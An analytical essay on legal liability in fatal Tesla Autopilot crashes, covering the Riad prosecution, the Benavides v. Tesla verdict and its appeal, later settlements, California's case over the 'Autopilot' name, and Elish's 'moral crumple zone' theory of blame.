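Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver, was using Autopilot in a Model S on December 29, 2019. The car left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system.

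| | Vasquez | Riad |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Paid operator of a test vehicle | Driver using Autopilot |
| Deaths | One | Two |
| Original charge | Negligent homicide | Two counts of vehicular manslaughter |
| Plea | Guilty to endangerment | No contest to both manslaughter counts |
| Main sentence | Three years' probation | Two years' probation |

Riad's no-contest plea meant that he accepted a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison but was sentenced to probation (Autobody News, *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*). *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* (The Truth About Cars) reports that he also received 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service. He had to pay $23,000 in restitution (Fortune, 2023).

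Experts saw the charges against a Tesla driver as a warning that others could be prosecuted if they relied on systems such as Autopilot, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). The warning may have little effect on the drivers who most need it, because people who look away when the system has always worked do not expect to crash, and so have no reason to consider prosecution.

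Riad had no employer to train him or set rules for him, so the car's safeguards were the only ones meant to keep him attentive. A judge sentenced him in June 2023, six months before Tesla filed its recall over those safeguards. A jury might have wanted to know about the recall when deciding how negligent he had been, though it would not necessarily have helped him, since running a red light at 74 mph is dangerous driving regardless of who designed the car.

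### Tesla's two wins in 2023

The first two Autopilot cases to reach juries were in California. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected Justine Hsu's claim that Autopilot had swerved her Model S into a curb on a city street and that the airbag had injured her. In October, a Riverside County jury also found for Tesla in a case over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a highway and hit a tree, badly injuring his two passengers.

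The jury in the fatal case cleared Tesla by a vote of 9 to 3, on its fourth day of deliberation. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had been drinking and concludes that the jury "had no trouble" clearing the company, which understates how close the verdict was.

In both cases, the plaintiffs said Autopilot had steered the car off course. This is hard to prove when the driver was also holding the wheel, and in Lee's case Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The plaintiffs in the Florida case argued instead that Autopilot's design let an inattentive driver keep using it on an unsuitable road, so they did not have to show a malfunction.

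The victims in Florida were also outside the Tesla, as Marquette University Law School points out. A jury may think that an owner who has read or dismissed Tesla's warnings accepted some of the risk, but the two victims were standing beside a parked car and had not accepted any.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane rural road with hardly any lighting. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph and left the automatic steering on.

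He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light, went straight across a T-shaped intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee told the 911 operator, "I dropped my phone," and said he had been looking down. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that distance would have given him 11 seconds to respond. He also knew that Autopilot would not stop for signs or traffic lights, though he said he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

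The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. When McGee overrode the speed limit 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also turned off automatic emergency braking.

McGee's earlier trips were important evidence against Tesla. In about three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", the penalty that shuts off Autosteer when a driver ignores its warnings. NHTSA had counted this penalty in Tesla's favor in 2017, but McGee frequently canceled it within moments by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, then continued on Autopilot. On his last trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

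### What each side said caused it

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that any driver can drop a phone. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot ran the same stop sign, and that McGee could have been distracted and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot.

The plaintiffs answered that Tesla only had to be a substantial cause of the crash, not the sole one, and that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee. Their expert Alan Moore said Tesla could have prevented the crash by limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, or by disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced shutoffs. Another expert, Mary Cummings, thought the suspension feature in Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day.

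The suspension argument is the plaintiffs' strongest because it rests on McGee's record. He had 23 strikeouts, so Moore's rule might have kept him off Autosteer for up to seven of his thirteen weeks with the car. Without Autosteer, he would have had to steer, and a driver who is steering can't search the floor for long before the car drifts. But he might still have looked down at the wrong moment, and no study could show what he would have done. Cummings herself called it speculative to say whether he would have used his phone.

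Tesla also said that no car built in 2019 could have avoided the crash. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, had driven other cars at about 60 mph toward the side of a parked Tahoe at night. Judge Beth Bloom allowed these tests but excluded his daytime tests, which he ran at 25 mph toward the back of a target. The nighttime tests are relevant to whether emergency braking could have saved Benavides Leon, but not to whether better monitoring would have made McGee look up.

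Tesla (2025) extended the argument to driver monitoring in its motion to overturn the verdict, saying that the experts had not named any 2019 car with every feature they wanted. That is a demanding test, and one of the features, a driver-facing camera, was already available in Cadillac's 2018 CT6, though it was not standard in the industry.

### The verdict and the damages

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla owed only its share of the compensation, but the jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone. The full amounts below come from the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Tesla's shares come from Insurance Journal.

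| | Full amount | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). The jury blamed the driver twice as much as Tesla, but did not accept that his fault excused the company. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the result in calling it a warning that a strategy of blaming the driver "may not hold water with juries".

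### The appeal

In August 2025, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Besides its arguments about McGee, it said that evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other crashes and its handling of the car's data had prejudiced the jury. The data had been contentious for years, and Tesla stressed in its motion that the judge had rejected a claim of bad faith before the trial. But Electrek reported that in October 2025 she sanctioned the company over crash data for conduct she called "willful" and "deliberate".

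Bloom upheld the judgment on February 20, 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the plaintiffs responded in September. They argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). In November, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

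The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no basis when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. This does not follow, because the jury's percentages divide the harm between the two parties, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company could behave very badly and still cause less than half of the harm.

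Tesla has better arguments under Florida law, which allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of egregious wrongdoing. In early 2025, a state appeals court found that the evidence in *Tesla v. Banner*, a suit over the Delray Beach crash, did not meet that standard. Tesla says the evidence about McGee's crash is essentially the same. One difference is that Tesla had logged McGee's 23 strikeouts, while the NTSB's account of Delray Beach describes no such history.

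Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, so the limit depends on which compensation figure is used. If it is Tesla's $42.6 million share, the $200 million award would have to fall by more than a third, to about $128 million. The award is well under the cap if the figure is the full $129 million, before the reduction for McGee's fault. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the award to $42.6 million.

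The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla on the cap, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, according to the same article.

Business groups object more broadly in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that companies will stop offering new safety features if offering one obliges them to add several more. This risk is real for some features. For example, braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms, and a company should be free to weigh that. Requiring a longer suspension after repeated strikeouts seems less likely to discourage useful inventions.

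### Settlements before trial

Most of the other suits have ended without a verdict. Tesla settled with the family of the Mountain View driver on confidential terms in April 2024, just before their trial was due to begin. It settled at least four more Autopilot suits between the Florida verdict and February 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

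Two more settlements followed in 2026. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in June Tesla settled a suit over the death of a pedestrian in a crash involving FSD, apparently the November 2023 crash that is now part of NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility. The September settlement concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck blocking lanes on a California freeway. The crash also badly injured his brother.

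In the Mendoza case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in May 2025 that the family could pursue a claim that Tesla fraudulently misrepresented Autopilot. The article says he found the name itself misleading. But at that stage a judge normally decides only whether the claims would be valid if the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so his ruling has less weight than a finding after a trial.

The settlements may have been a response to the Florida verdict, since the timing fits, but Tesla had already settled the Mountain View case more than a year before that verdict. A confidential settlement does not establish who was at fault, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win. It also keeps internal documents and testimony out of public view, which makes it harder to learn how Tesla designed its safeguards.

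### California's case over the names

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state.

The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but delayed the suspension to give Tesla time to comply. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and dropped the suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. The company sued to overturn the finding.

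California had to show only that the names were likely to mislead, not that they had caused a crash. A plaintiff in a crash case has to prove more. McGee said Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Cummings had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The best figure in the court's order comes from a German survey that Tesla commissioned, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Most drivers understood that it could not, but with two million cars in the fleet, even a small share of drivers would be a large number of people.

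### The moral crumple zone

Critics see cases like Vasquez's as examples of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what the system did. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her view, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, whether or not anyone intends this.

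Elish argues that automation distributes control. Engineers decide what the software will do, managers decide how people will supervise it, and the operator deals with whatever is left. But courts and the public still tend to look for a person at the controls. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, the operators had to make sense of confusing information from a failing system.

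The charges in the Tempe case fit the theory. Uber decided to withhold braking for a second, turn off Volvo's emergency braking and remove the second operator, but the only criminal case was against Vasquez. Clearing the company also helped bring that case, because it let Maricopa County's prosecutors take the file back.

The theory fits less well on control. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to use them. She was looking down, whereas the Air France pilots were trying to save their aircraft.

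This is the basis of the strongest reply to Elish. A person who accepts a duty to watch, understands why it matters and knowingly neglects it deserves blame, even if someone else made the neglect more likely. Vasquez was trained to watch the road and knew that Uber banned phones. It is hard to see why Uber's conduct should excuse her if hers excused nobody else.

The same reply applies to Riad, perhaps more strongly, because he chose to use Autopilot and no employer had asked him to watch it for hours. He could have braked for the red light. But Tesla had designed the system's checks on whether he was paying attention, and NHTSA later judged those checks too weak. As in Tempe, the criminal case dealt only with the driver.

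Both arguments can be right, because a driver and a company can share the blame for a crash. Elish's argument is consistent with the guilt of Vasquez and Riad, since the companies may also have done too little. The Florida jury held a distracted driver mainly responsible for a death but also found that Tesla had contributed to it. A criminal court cannot divide fault by percentages as that jury did, though prosecutors can charge more than one party.

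The reply also depends on whether Vasquez knowingly neglected her duty. It applies in full if she was watching television. But if she was reading work messages that Uber expected her to follow, as her lawyers claimed, she was neglecting one duty to carry out another, and Elish's description would fit her much better.
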